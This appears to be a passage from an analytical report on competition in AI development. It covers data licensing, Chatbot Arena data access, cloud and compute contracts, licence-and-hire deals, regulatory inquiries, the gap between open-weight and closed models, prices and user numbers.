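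Sellers can still shut out companies that don't pay. After its deal with Google, Reddit blocked other search engines' crawlers, which left Google as the only search engine with access to it. Radsch also describes indirect ways that deals can tie a publisher to one developer. For example, some publishers get part of their payment as credits for the buyer's AI tools, and switching becomes costly once they have built products on those tools. They can still sell the same articles to other developers.

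### Whether licences favour rich developers

Peukert argues in a symposium on the competition-policy site ProMarket that licensing will entrench the largest AI companies. Negotiating and auditing large contracts takes specialised staff and a lot of capital, which small developers lack. Developers also have to keep paying, because data ages. In a field experiment by Peukert and colleagues, personalised news recommendations lost all their effect on clicks after a day and a half without new data about the reader. Language models go out of date more slowly, but one with no recent information is of little use for questions about this week's news.

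In the same symposium, Sag doubts that licences could ever supply most of a model's training data. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and Sag calculates that the *New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to produce that many. At that rate, about 47 million tokens a year, a century of the newspaper would increase Llama 3's training data by 0.03 percent. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas put the exponent that relates dataset size to performance between 0.3 and 0.5, so the extra century would reduce the model's error by less than 0.02 percent.

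That calculation treats every token as equally valuable, which buyers clearly don't believe. Sag accepts that the newspaper may be worth paying for as "the cherry on top". The argument is about volume and leaves open whether a small amount of excellent material matters a lot in the later stages of training.

*Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic became a frontier developer without a licence from any news publisher, because it believed that American copyright law allowed it to train on what it collected. News licences therefore weren't necessary for building a leading model, though they may be more important for running one. *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese account of the same deal, reports that some publishers had blocked Anthropic's crawlers to force it to negotiate, and that Claude struggled with questions about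 current events as a result.

Licences also appear cheap compared with compute. At the reported rates, a developer could license News Corp, Reddit and the *New York Times* for about $135 million a year. Anthropic pays SpaceX that much for computing about every three days. A start-up with $1.1 billion, such as Ineffable Intelligence, could afford all three licences, but a university group or a small company could not. Peukert's argument is therefore much stronger for small developers than for well-funded newcomers.

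Lawsuits may be a more serious barrier than licence fees. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle a class action over books it had used without permission. The settlement is more than twice the combined value of the deals with listed prices in Jia and colleagues' list. Anthropic could afford it, but it would have bankrupted most start-ups. Radsch argues more generally that legal uncertainty favours companies that can survive being wrong about the law.

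Much therefore depends on whether courts rule that training is covered by *fair use*, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. If it is, newcomers can keep using whatever public material they can still reach, and licences are a useful extra. If it isn't, no developer could buy permission for the whole web, but companies with large stores of user data and money for settlements would probably suffer least.

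Peukert proposes a compulsory licence that would let any developer train on copyrighted web material for a regulated fee. Sag objects that nobody can tell which works influenced a model, so the fees could not be paid to the right creators. This is a serious problem for creators but matters less for competition, because a blanket licence would open the material to small developers however the authorities divided the fees.

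Oderinwale and Kazlauskas find that the data market remains fragmented, meaning that buyers and sellers negotiate each deal separately, without standard units or prices. A buyer can't judge a dataset without seeing it, and once it has seen the data it could copy it. Fragmentation makes it hard for one company to corner the supply, but it also makes each purchase slower and more expensive, which companies with large legal departments can handle more easily. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) finds that local and specialist publishers are almost entirely absent from the licensing market. The essay draws on work from the Open Markets Institute, so it isn't independent support for Radsch.

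### Chatbot conversations and Chatbot Arena

Neither list of deals includes a sale of chatbot conversations. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe an implicit exchange in which users get a free or cheap service and the company gets the right to train on what they write. If conversations give developers a growing advantage, as the feedback theory predicts, that advantage would come from the data competitors would find hardest to obtain.

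Developers don't publish their conversation logs, but outsiders have measured access to a smaller collection, the data from Chatbot Arena. On this website, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The votes produce a widely watched ranking, and developers can collect the prompts and votes for their own models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) combined records of 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and estimated each provider's share of the data from the number of contests its models took part in.

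| Provider or group | Estimated share of Arena data (percent) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4 |
| Google | 19.2 |
| OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together | 62.8 |
| 83 open-weight models together | 29.7 |
| 41 fully open-source models together | 8.9 |

The groups overlap, since Meta's models are open-weight. Shares of contests also don't measure how much data any one company holds exclusively, because each prompt goes to two models, often from different companies.

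The site's own practices produced much of the inequality. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34 percent of a day's contests, while the highest share for Reka, a smaller developer, was 3.3 percent. Some companies could also test unreleased versions privately, and Meta had 27 on the site before it released Llama 4. When Singh and colleagues tried this, testing three versions instead of one raised the share of prompts they collected from 5.9 to 19.4 percent. Developers who ran models on their own servers received every prompt sent to those models, while those who used another company's servers could often get only a fifth of the data about theirs.

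To test whether Arena data helped, Singh and colleagues trained a small model three times, changing only the amount of Arena data. They ran each resulting model on 500 difficult Arena prompts and counted how often it beat a small Llama model, with a version of GPT-4o as the judge.

| Arena data in the training mix (percent) | Wins against Llama (percent) | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test (percent) |
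|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30 | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70 | 49.9 | 65.9 |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate but did not improve general knowledge, as measured by MMLU. Part of the explanation is that visitors repeated about 7 percent of the December 2024 prompts word for word in January. Unequal access therefore distorted the ranking, but the experiment provides no evidence that it made the favoured companies' models more capable in general. The experiment was also small, and MMLU can't detect whether a model has become better at conversation. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes in the same ranking. They disclose this, and anyone can check part of their evidence against public records.

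The study also weakens an argument that AI development is not concentrated. The small gap that Korinek and Vipra reported between the leading models came from blind comparisons by users. If the leading companies all tune their models to please such users, the models' scores may be closer than their abilities.

### Open data, synthetic data and rivals' outputs

Developers without user data or licences can still use large free collections. Common Crawl offers copies of much of the web, LAION offers billions of captioned images, and the Protein Data Bank offers the structures of biological molecules. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that these collections limit what commercial sellers can charge. They also cite an estimate that the public internet contains about 15 trillion tokens of text. Meta had already used that many for Llama 3, so the leading developers can't get far ahead of others just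 by collecting more public text.

Developers who train on open data collections haven't matched the results of companies that keep their models' parameters private. Those companies' models tended to rank higher on Chatbot Arena than open models. But the companies usually also have more compute and staff, and Chatbot Arena's ranking method favoured them, so the difference doesn't show that open data is worse.

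Synthetic data could make developers less dependent on the owners of human writing. Radsch doubts it will put developers on an equal footing, because producing good synthetic data requires a strong model, and strong models have so far required large amounts of human data. Models that train repeatedly on other models' output can also deteriorate, a problem known as *model collapse*. Jia and colleagues add that good synthetic data takes expertise, compute and careful filtering.

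These objections apply less where a computer can check the answers, as in maths, because a developer can generate many attempts and train on the correct ones without anyone's archive. Radsch explicitly excludes synthetic mathematical data and physics simulations from the argument. Growing use of such data would make chips more important and data holdings less so.

A newcomer can also distil a leader's model and gain some of the benefit of the leader's private data without access to the data itself. The leader can try to block this, but once a company releases a capable open-weight model, anyone can distil it.

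### How data compares with chips

The case that a few developers control a necessary input is considerably weaker for data than for chips. The best-known archives have several buyers, they cost little compared with a frontier developer's computing bill, and Anthropic reached the frontier without news licences. A developer can usually find a substitute for an archive it can't get, but it can't train a large model without chips.

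User data is the main exception. The collections of videos at Google and conversations at OpenAI are large, constantly added to and closed to competitors. Nobody outside these companies knows how much this data improves their models. If it proved decisive, the companies with the most users would have an advantage that competitors could not easily overcome with money or open datasets.

The evidence for this comparison is also much weaker than the evidence for the chip estimates. Epoch AI can work from sales figures and electricity use, but copying data leaves few such traces, and no census of data holdings exists. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe the records that would settle the question, which would show which datasets each company trains on, how well its models perform and how much they earn. No such records are public, so the available evidence is mostly about who could get data and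 much less about who gained from having it.

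## Cases: cloud deals, hiring deals and competition inquiries

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so depending on the contract, a supplier might be able to slow them down, learn their plans or take a share of their revenue. Securities filings in 2026 revealed the terms of several such contracts. These are among the industry's largest deals, so they are good evidence of the means of control a supplier can obtain, but not of how often suppliers obtain them.

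### Microsoft and OpenAI

In a typical cloud partnership, a cloud company invests in a developer, and the developer spends much of the money renting the investor's chips. If the cloud company invests $10 billion and gets $8 billion back as rent, its stake in the developer has cost it $2 billion plus the expense of running the chips. The developer gets compute it might not otherwise afford. In return, it usually lets the investor sell its models, and it may pay the investor a share of its revenue.

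Microsoft, which first invested in OpenAI in 2019, has all of these arrangements with it.

| What changes hands | Direction | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Microsoft to OpenAI | $13 billion promised; a stake of about 27 percent in October 2025 |
| Compute | Microsoft to OpenAI | OpenAI promised in 2025 to buy another $250 billion of cloud services |
| Models | OpenAI to Microsoft | A licence until 2032, non-exclusive since April 2026 |
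| Revenue share | OpenAI to Microsoft | Until 2030, up to a total cap |

*OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, an article by 陆 (2026) in the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, reports that by June 2026 Microsoft had paid in $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had committed to OpenAI. In the year to that month, Microsoft took in $24.1 billion from its agreements with OpenAI, which still owed it $6 billion. The next quarter brought in $10 billion. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) notes that this was 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue and more than it made from Xbox. These sums from OpenAI combine rent for chips with revenue-share payments, and Microsoft doesn't publish the split.

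Microsoft and OpenAI depend on each other. 陆 estimates that OpenAI supplied about 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue. OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026 averages $12.5 billion a quarter, so Microsoft was probably still OpenAI's largest supplier by far.

Microsoft was once OpenAI's only cloud supplier, but both companies have since looked for other partners. Amazon announced in February 2026 that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and in April OpenAI won the right to offer its models on other companies' clouds. Microsoft has invested in Anthropic and Mistral, and in June it released seven models of its own. Exclusive terms didn't last even in the partnership best known for them. The $250 billion promise is harder to get out of, and 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) still listed it among the terms in October.

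### Anthropic and its cloud suppliers

Anthropic published much more about its contracts when it prepared to go public. The spending minimums in the table come from its amended filing of 2 November, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Most of the other terms come from an October version of the filing, which *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes in detail.

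| Supplier | Anthropic's minimum spending | Runs until | Supplier's recent investment in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | July 2033 | $10 billion, with up to $20 billion more on conditions |
| Amazon | $110 billion | April 2036 | $5 billion, with up to $15 billion more on conditions |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Up to $5 billion, promised in 2025 |

Anthropic owes these minimums even if it doesn't use the chips. It can end the contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach, though it can also cancel any capacity that Microsoft never delivers.

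The suppliers' own money would cover only a small part of these contracts, although critics often call such deals circular because that money comes back to the supplier as sales. If Anthropic drew everything on offer, Google's $30 billion would cover a quarter of the Google minimum, and Amazon's $20 billion would cover less than a fifth of the Amazon minimum. Anthropic has to find the rest from customers and other investors.

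The conditions on the extra money give the suppliers some influence. Google can defer part of its funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets, and Amazon releases its funding in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Neither gets much formal power. The shares they bought in 2026 carry no votes, and the agreements cap Google's stake at 14.99 percent and Amazon's at 12 percent. But each investor can waive its cap, so the caps do little to protect Anthropic.

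Anthropic worries more about what its suppliers could do as competitors. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's warning that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and use what they learn about its business to compete with it. A supplier that runs short of chips would have to choose between serving Anthropic and running its own AI products. All three suppliers also buy Anthropic's models.

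Anthropic has two ways to limit its dependence on rivals. It can move work between four makes of chip, which gives it bargaining power with suppliers. It is also arranging its own data centres, where partners provide the buildings and power and Anthropic leases the chips, for $125.2 billion in rent over five years. The data centre plan makes it more dependent on lenders, however. The chip company Broadcom will finance up to $42 billion of the rent at 9 percent interest, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

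### Renting from a rival

SpaceX competes directly with Anthropic through its SpaceXAI unit, which develops the Grok models. Early in 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil", but by May SpaceX was renting Anthropic a data centre. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes Musk's explanation that he had met Anthropic's staff and that SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2. Fortune (2026) explains the deal more simply, saying that Grok had too few users to fill SpaceX's chips and Anthropic needed more chips to serve its users.

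By October, Anthropic and SpaceX had agreed to raise the rent from $1.25 billion a month to about $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December. The total could reach $120.5 billion by 2029. By comparison, Anthropic's minimum payments to Google average about $1.5 billion a month over the remaining years.

Unlike the cloud contracts, this one is easy to end. Either company can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, so Anthropic could lose the first part of the capacity by early April and the rest by the end of May.

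In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion, about half of its compute spending, on short-term contracts. SpaceX meanwhile reported that an unnamed "Customer B" had supplied 34.5 percent of its revenue, also about $5 billion. Bloomberg identified this customer as Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that the two sums match but warns that neither company's filing confirms the connection. If the connection holds, roughly half of Anthropic's compute spending that quarter went to SpaceX, a competitor. SpaceX would have supplied a smaller share of the compute itself, since short-term compute costs significantly more per unit.

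SpaceX denies that it depends on Anthropic in turn. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) recounts that when American securities regulators asked in May why SpaceX had not filed the contracts, the company answered that it could easily find other users for the chips during a shortage. Its other deals partly support this claim. Google pays it about $920 million a month, and *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (The News International, 2026) reports another deal worth $1.11 billion a month from December. But SpaceX has not yet had to find a new tenant for $3.1 billion a month of capacity, and its position would weaken if the shortage ended.

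The lease gave Anthropic a fourth large supplier, which improved its bargaining position with the other three, but it also left Anthropic dependent on a rival that could withdraw the chips. It moved chips from a developer with spare capacity to one of the leaders, so the use of compute became more concentrated even though its ownership did not change. An owner could use the exit clause to withdraw chips from a developer it thought was acting recklessly, which might help prevent a catastrophe, but it could also threaten to withdraw them to get something for itself.

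### Anthropic's $900 billion in commitments

In its filing of 2 November, Anthropic put its total purchase and lease commitments at $895.4 billion, mostly for compute. The total rose to $900.9 billion in the next version, on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Half of that amount falls before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

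Anthropic is not certain to pay about $213.8 billion of its $895.4 billion in commitments, because that portion depends on conditions such as a supplier finding finance or getting permits, or belongs to cancellable contracts. But the total leaves out a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

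Anthropic expects $70.7 billion of its commitments to fall due in the 12 months after September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion comes to $68 billion a year, which is less than the commitments alone. Revenue rose 47 percent from the previous quarter, but most of Anthropic's customers pay by use and can leave at short notice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the future revenue under contract in June at about $10.8 billion.

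Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic plans around a pessimistic scenario, near the 10th percentile of the growth it thinks possible. Ordering too little compute is also risky, because customers who can't get enough of Claude will go elsewhere.

Commitments on this scale also affect other developers. Newcomers cannot use chips that Anthropic has reserved, although the promise of payment also helps suppliers finance data centres they might not otherwise build. The commitments may also affect safety, because a developer that paused for six months to investigate a dangerous model would still owe rent, with less new revenue to pay it. This would add to the costs of delay in Gan's model of the race and make a voluntary slowdown harder to afford.

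### Licence-and-hire deals

A large firm that wants a start-up's researchers can buy the company, or it can hire those it wants and license the start-up's technology. Hiring and licensing is quicker and attracts less scrutiny. American law requires companies to notify the authorities before large purchases of shares or assets, and a non-exclusive licence combined with job offers usually counts as neither.

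Microsoft's deal with Inflection in March 2024 set the pattern for later hiring deals. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion the year before and made a chatbot called Pi. Microsoft hired two of its three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its roughly 70 employees. It reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models, and Inflection used the money to repay its investors. Suleyman took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI. Inflection continued under a new chief executive, but it stopped competing to build the most advanced models and turned to adapting models for businesses.

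In July 2025, two companies divided up Windsurf, a start-up that made a coding tool. OpenAI had agreed to buy it for about $3 billion, but the deal fell through, reportedly in part because Microsoft's contract with OpenAI would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology. Google then paid about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence and hired the chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and some of the research staff. Within days, the start-up Cognition bought what remained, including the product, the brand and the customers.

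The Inflection deal removed a would-be frontier developer from competition, while in Windsurf's case Google gained the researchers and an independent company continued the product. If the reports about Microsoft are right, the Windsurf case also suggests that a cloud partnership can affect deals well beyond the two partners.

These cases became famous because the sums were large and the founders well known. Nobody has to register a licence-and-hire deal, so there could be many smaller, unreported ones. It is also hard to know what the start-ups would have achieved without the deals, since Inflection, for example, might have run out of money.

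### What competition authorities found

Competition authorities can demand documents that researchers and journalists never see. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. Its staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*.

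The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained shares in the developers, rights to part of their revenue and, in some cases, rights to be consulted or to limit the developers' work with other clouds. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud services. The partners also exchanged technical knowledge, staff time and confidential business information. The staff identified three dangers for competition: other developers could find it harder to get chips and engineers, the partnered developers could find it costly to switch clouds, and the cloud companies could learn things that their competitors could not.

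The report described these as possibilities to watch and didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who became the FTC's chairman days later, accepted the account of the contracts but called the discussion of competitive harm premature. The account of the contracts is therefore the more solid part, though it describes terms the companies have since rewritten.

The UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed five deals.

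| Deal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024: outside merger law | Microsoft had too little influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024: a merger, cleared | Inflection was a weak competitor |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024: outside merger law | Anthropic's British sales and the companies' combined market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024: outside merger law | Google had not gained material influence |
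| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025: outside merger law | Microsoft had influence but not control |

Of the five cases, the CMA judged the effect on competition only in Inflection. In the other four, it decided that it had no power to intervene, though news reports often described all five as cleared. It said that its OpenAI decision was not a finding that the deal raised no competition concerns. The Inflection decision also established that hiring a team and licensing its technology can count as a merger in Britain.

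The companies all answered that the partnerships help competition. Microsoft said its partnership had produced one of the world's most successful AI start-ups. Amazon and Google said Anthropic was free to use other clouds, and Anthropic said no investor limited its independence. The 2026 filings partly support these claims, because they show that Anthropic buys from several competing suppliers. They also show that its freedom is limited, because it can add suppliers far more easily than it can leave existing ones.

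The inquiries covered only a small part of the field. In April 2024 the CMA counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the largest technology companies, most of which no authority has described in comparable detail. Some of the inquiries' reasoning is also out of date. Anthropic's British sales were below the £70 million threshold in 2024. The threshold has since risen to £100 million, but at its third-quarter revenue rate, Anthropic would exceed that if 0.2 percent of its revenue came from Britain.

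## Market observation: rival models, prices and users

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, published a new version of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests into one score. Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models, but five developers each led on at least one test. One of them, the Chinese company Moonshot, led on a test of command-line work with its Kimi K3.1 Pro. All Chinese companies together officially owned fewer chips than OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025, so a developer with relatively little compute can still build a model that is best at something.

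### Measuring the open-weight lag

A business that dislikes the leading developers' terms can run an open-weight model instead, so those developers' power depends partly on how good open-weight models are. Analysts usually express the gap between open and closed models as a lag, the time since a closed model first reached the open model's score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated this lag in days, using another Artificial Analysis index that puts old and new models on one scale.

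| Model | Developer | Score | Lag when the weights came out (days) | Lag on 3 December 2026 (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | Anthropic | 368 | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 337 | 64 | 93 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 323 | 175 | 177 |

Kimi was the best open-weight model, and Ergo was the best American one. Mistral had also released the weights of a trillion-parameter model, Large 4, in late October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. If Artificial Analysis had tested Large 4 by then, the model must have scored below Kimi.

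Kimi's lag grew by 29 days in the 29 days after its release, because the lag increases every day until a better open model comes out. A one-point difference in score can also change the lag by months. Suppose the best closed model scores 320 in January and a new one scores 340 in June. An open model released in July has a lag of one month if it scores 321 and six months if it scores 320. The three months between Kimi and Ergo may therefore exaggerate the difference between them.

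Epoch AI reduces these problems by averaging over time. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than the best open-weight model available that day. The average lag was four months. To allow for noise, Epoch AI recalculated all the scores many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 percent of the recalculations, a low threshold that favors open models. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months. Raschka makes no allowance for noise, so Kimi's three-month lag is better compared with the six-month figure, though the two indexes use different tests.

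The lag shows no clear trend. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the lag seems to have widened slightly. But Raschka's figures for the lag at release rose and then fell, from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 to 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Comparisons over several years also depend on the choice of tests. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) warns that models from 2023 all score so low on today's hard tests that their order is mostly noise. SemiAnalysis instead used tests from each period and set the period's best result to 100. On that scale, Llama-2-70B scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, while DeepSeek V3 nearly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, with 94.1 against 95.5. Open models clearly caught up a lot between those two comparisons. Since then, the lag has mostly stayed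 between two and six months.

### Why a lag of a few months can mislead

An open-weight model can be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable than the best of them. In June 2026, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 51 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use. According to yaroslavvb, this matched GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model already scored 60.

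How much ability a month represents depends on the speed of progress. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete, with length defined by the time a person would need. It estimated a lag of about 4.4 months. The longest task that closed models could manage was doubling every 5.5 months, so the ratio between closed and open models was

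2^(lag / doubling time) = 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74

A closed model could thus handle tasks 1.74 times as long as an open model could. If progress were twice as fast, the same lag would mean tasks three times as long. Mozilla also finds that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, which would close the gap in about 11 months if open and closed models kept improving at their current rates. However, Mozilla campaigns for open software, and Epoch AI finds that the lag is growing slightly.

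The lag also varies by skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at six to seven months for computer security in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. It also lists an experiment in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A model half a year behind can therefore still be dangerous, which weakens the argument that regulators need to watch only the most advanced models.

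Public tests probably overstate the ability of open models. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests. When Artificial Analysis switched to an index that gives 60 percent of its weight to tests with private questions or answers, the gap between the best closed model and Kimi K3.1 Pro widened from 3 points to 12. The switch also changed some of the subjects tested, so the private tests may explain only part of the increase.

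The most serious omission is unreleased models. Epoch AI notes that leading laboratories sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its dataset includes one unreleased system, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, without an overall score. If Anthropic had used Fable 5.1 internally for three months before releasing it, Kimi's real lag behind Anthropic in December would be six months rather than three. Open-weight developers can withhold models too, but the argument about a small group seizing power concerns the best model anyone has, which a comparison of released models can't measure.

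### Training compute and model quality

The theory predicts that the developers with the most training compute have the best models. Epoch AI's dataset includes estimates of how many arithmetic operations were used to train some models, which allow a rough test.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training operations | Epoch AI's capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
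| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

xAI used about 7.6 times as much compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, and got a lower score. Six months later, Moonshot reached about the same level as Grok 4 with roughly one eighty-sixth of the compute. The scores' intervals overlap, and Epoch AI calls its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but an error large enough to remove an 86-fold difference is unlikely.

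This is consistent with the scaling laws, which describe the effect of adding compute when the method stays the same. Moonshot worked later, with better methods, and may have distilled stronger models. It also didn't reach the frontier, since OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was already out and scored 153.7. The figures show that imitating a half-year-old model can take very little compute.

Compute predicts which developers are in the leading group better than it predicts their order within it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the three developers that used more than a million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, also had the six best models on the Intelligence Index in October 2026. Google DeepMind may have had the most compute for research and training, but its best model scored 50, against 58 for Anthropic's and 57 for OpenAI's. The three were closer on Epoch AI's index. Mantell and Stewart (2026)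 reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1.

### Prices and market power

A developer has market power if it can keep its price well above the cost of serving a customer without losing the customer to a rival. Artificial Analysis records what it pays to run each model on its tests. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports this amount for the leading model, and its *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) reports it for a cheap one.

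| Model | Developer | Intelligence Index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 | $26.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 55 | $1.27 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 44 | $6.95 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 36 | $0.41 |
| Muse Ember | Meta | 36 | $0.14 |

Fable 5.2 costs about 190 times as much per task as Muse Ember. Its price per token is 80 times as high, and most of the remaining difference is probably due to how many tokens it uses. It generated 275 million output tokens on the tests, while the median for comparable models was 73 million.

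These prices show roughly at what level of performance any market power Anthropic has would end, but they can't establish how much it has, because nobody outside the company knows what it costs to produce a token. Customers who need the best model have to pay Anthropic's price, but those who can accept a score of 55 can pay OpenAI a twentieth as much. At a score of 36, Anthropic's own cheap model costs three times as much as Meta's. Open-weight models aren't always the cheapest. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 33 and cost $0.60 per task, about four times as much as Muse Ember.

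Even Anthropic, the leader, has cut its token prices. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the new models cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20 percent less than their predecessors. The cost per task at the highest effort setting nevertheless doubled, from $13.04 for Fable 5.1 to $26.54 for Fable 5.2, so the best available result has become more expensive.

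Prices are falling across the market too. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, analyzed payments by customers of the financial technology company Ramp and found that the average price per million tokens fell 21 percent in a month. A switch to cheaper models could explain such a fall, but frontier models' share of spending rose slightly in October, from 67.7 to 69.5 percent, which by itself would have raised the average. So prices must have fallen for frontier models, cheaper models or both, unless customers switched to cheaper models within those groups.

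Prices fell in a year when chips were scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold. Sellers with market power would normally raise prices in a shortage, so the drop suggests strong competition between developers, although more efficient models could also have lowered developers' costs.

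### Chatbot users

In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users, mostly of ChatGPT, in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. A month later, Alphabet said Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

A weekly user count is stricter than a monthly one. Suppose a chatbot has 100 users in a four-week month, of whom 40 use it every week and 60 use it in only one week. Its monthly count is 100, but its average weekly count is 55 (40 + 60/4). OpenAI's monthly figure must be at least 1.2 billion, and Gemini's weekly figure is probably well below its monthly one, so OpenAI's lead is larger than the gap between OpenAI's weekly figure and Gemini's monthly one.

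Adding the two figures would also be wrong, because many people use both products and would be counted twice. Each company also sets its own definition of a user. Neither figure measures how much people use the product, so someone who asks for one recipe counts as much as someone who works with a chatbot all day.

Growth rates are safer to compare, as long as neither company changes how it counts users. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users in October 2025 by Sam Altman's count, so OpenAI's figure grew by up to half in about a year. Gemini grew about 54 percent, from 650 million to 1 billion. Neither company seems to be pulling far ahead of the other, although a strong feedback loop from users would predict that one would.

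### Business spending

Payment records are more independent than the companies' own announcements. Kharazian reports that 56.8 percent of American businesses on Ramp paid for AI in October 2026. Of all the businesses, 44.8 percent paid Anthropic, 40.6 percent paid OpenAI and 6.3 percent paid SpaceXAI. Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in May, with 41 percent to 39, according to Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026), a French article on the same data.

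If 44.8 percent of businesses pay Anthropic and 40.6 percent pay OpenAI, but only 56.8 percent pay any AI supplier, then at least 28.6 percent pay both (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8). That is at least half of the businesses that pay for AI, so habit has not kept them with a single supplier.

In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026) explains that Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 businesses and counts any payment for AI during the month. The index therefore describes Ramp's customers rather than all American companies, and it counts a $20 subscription the same as a contract worth millions. This difference in spending matters because, according to Kharazian, 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue.

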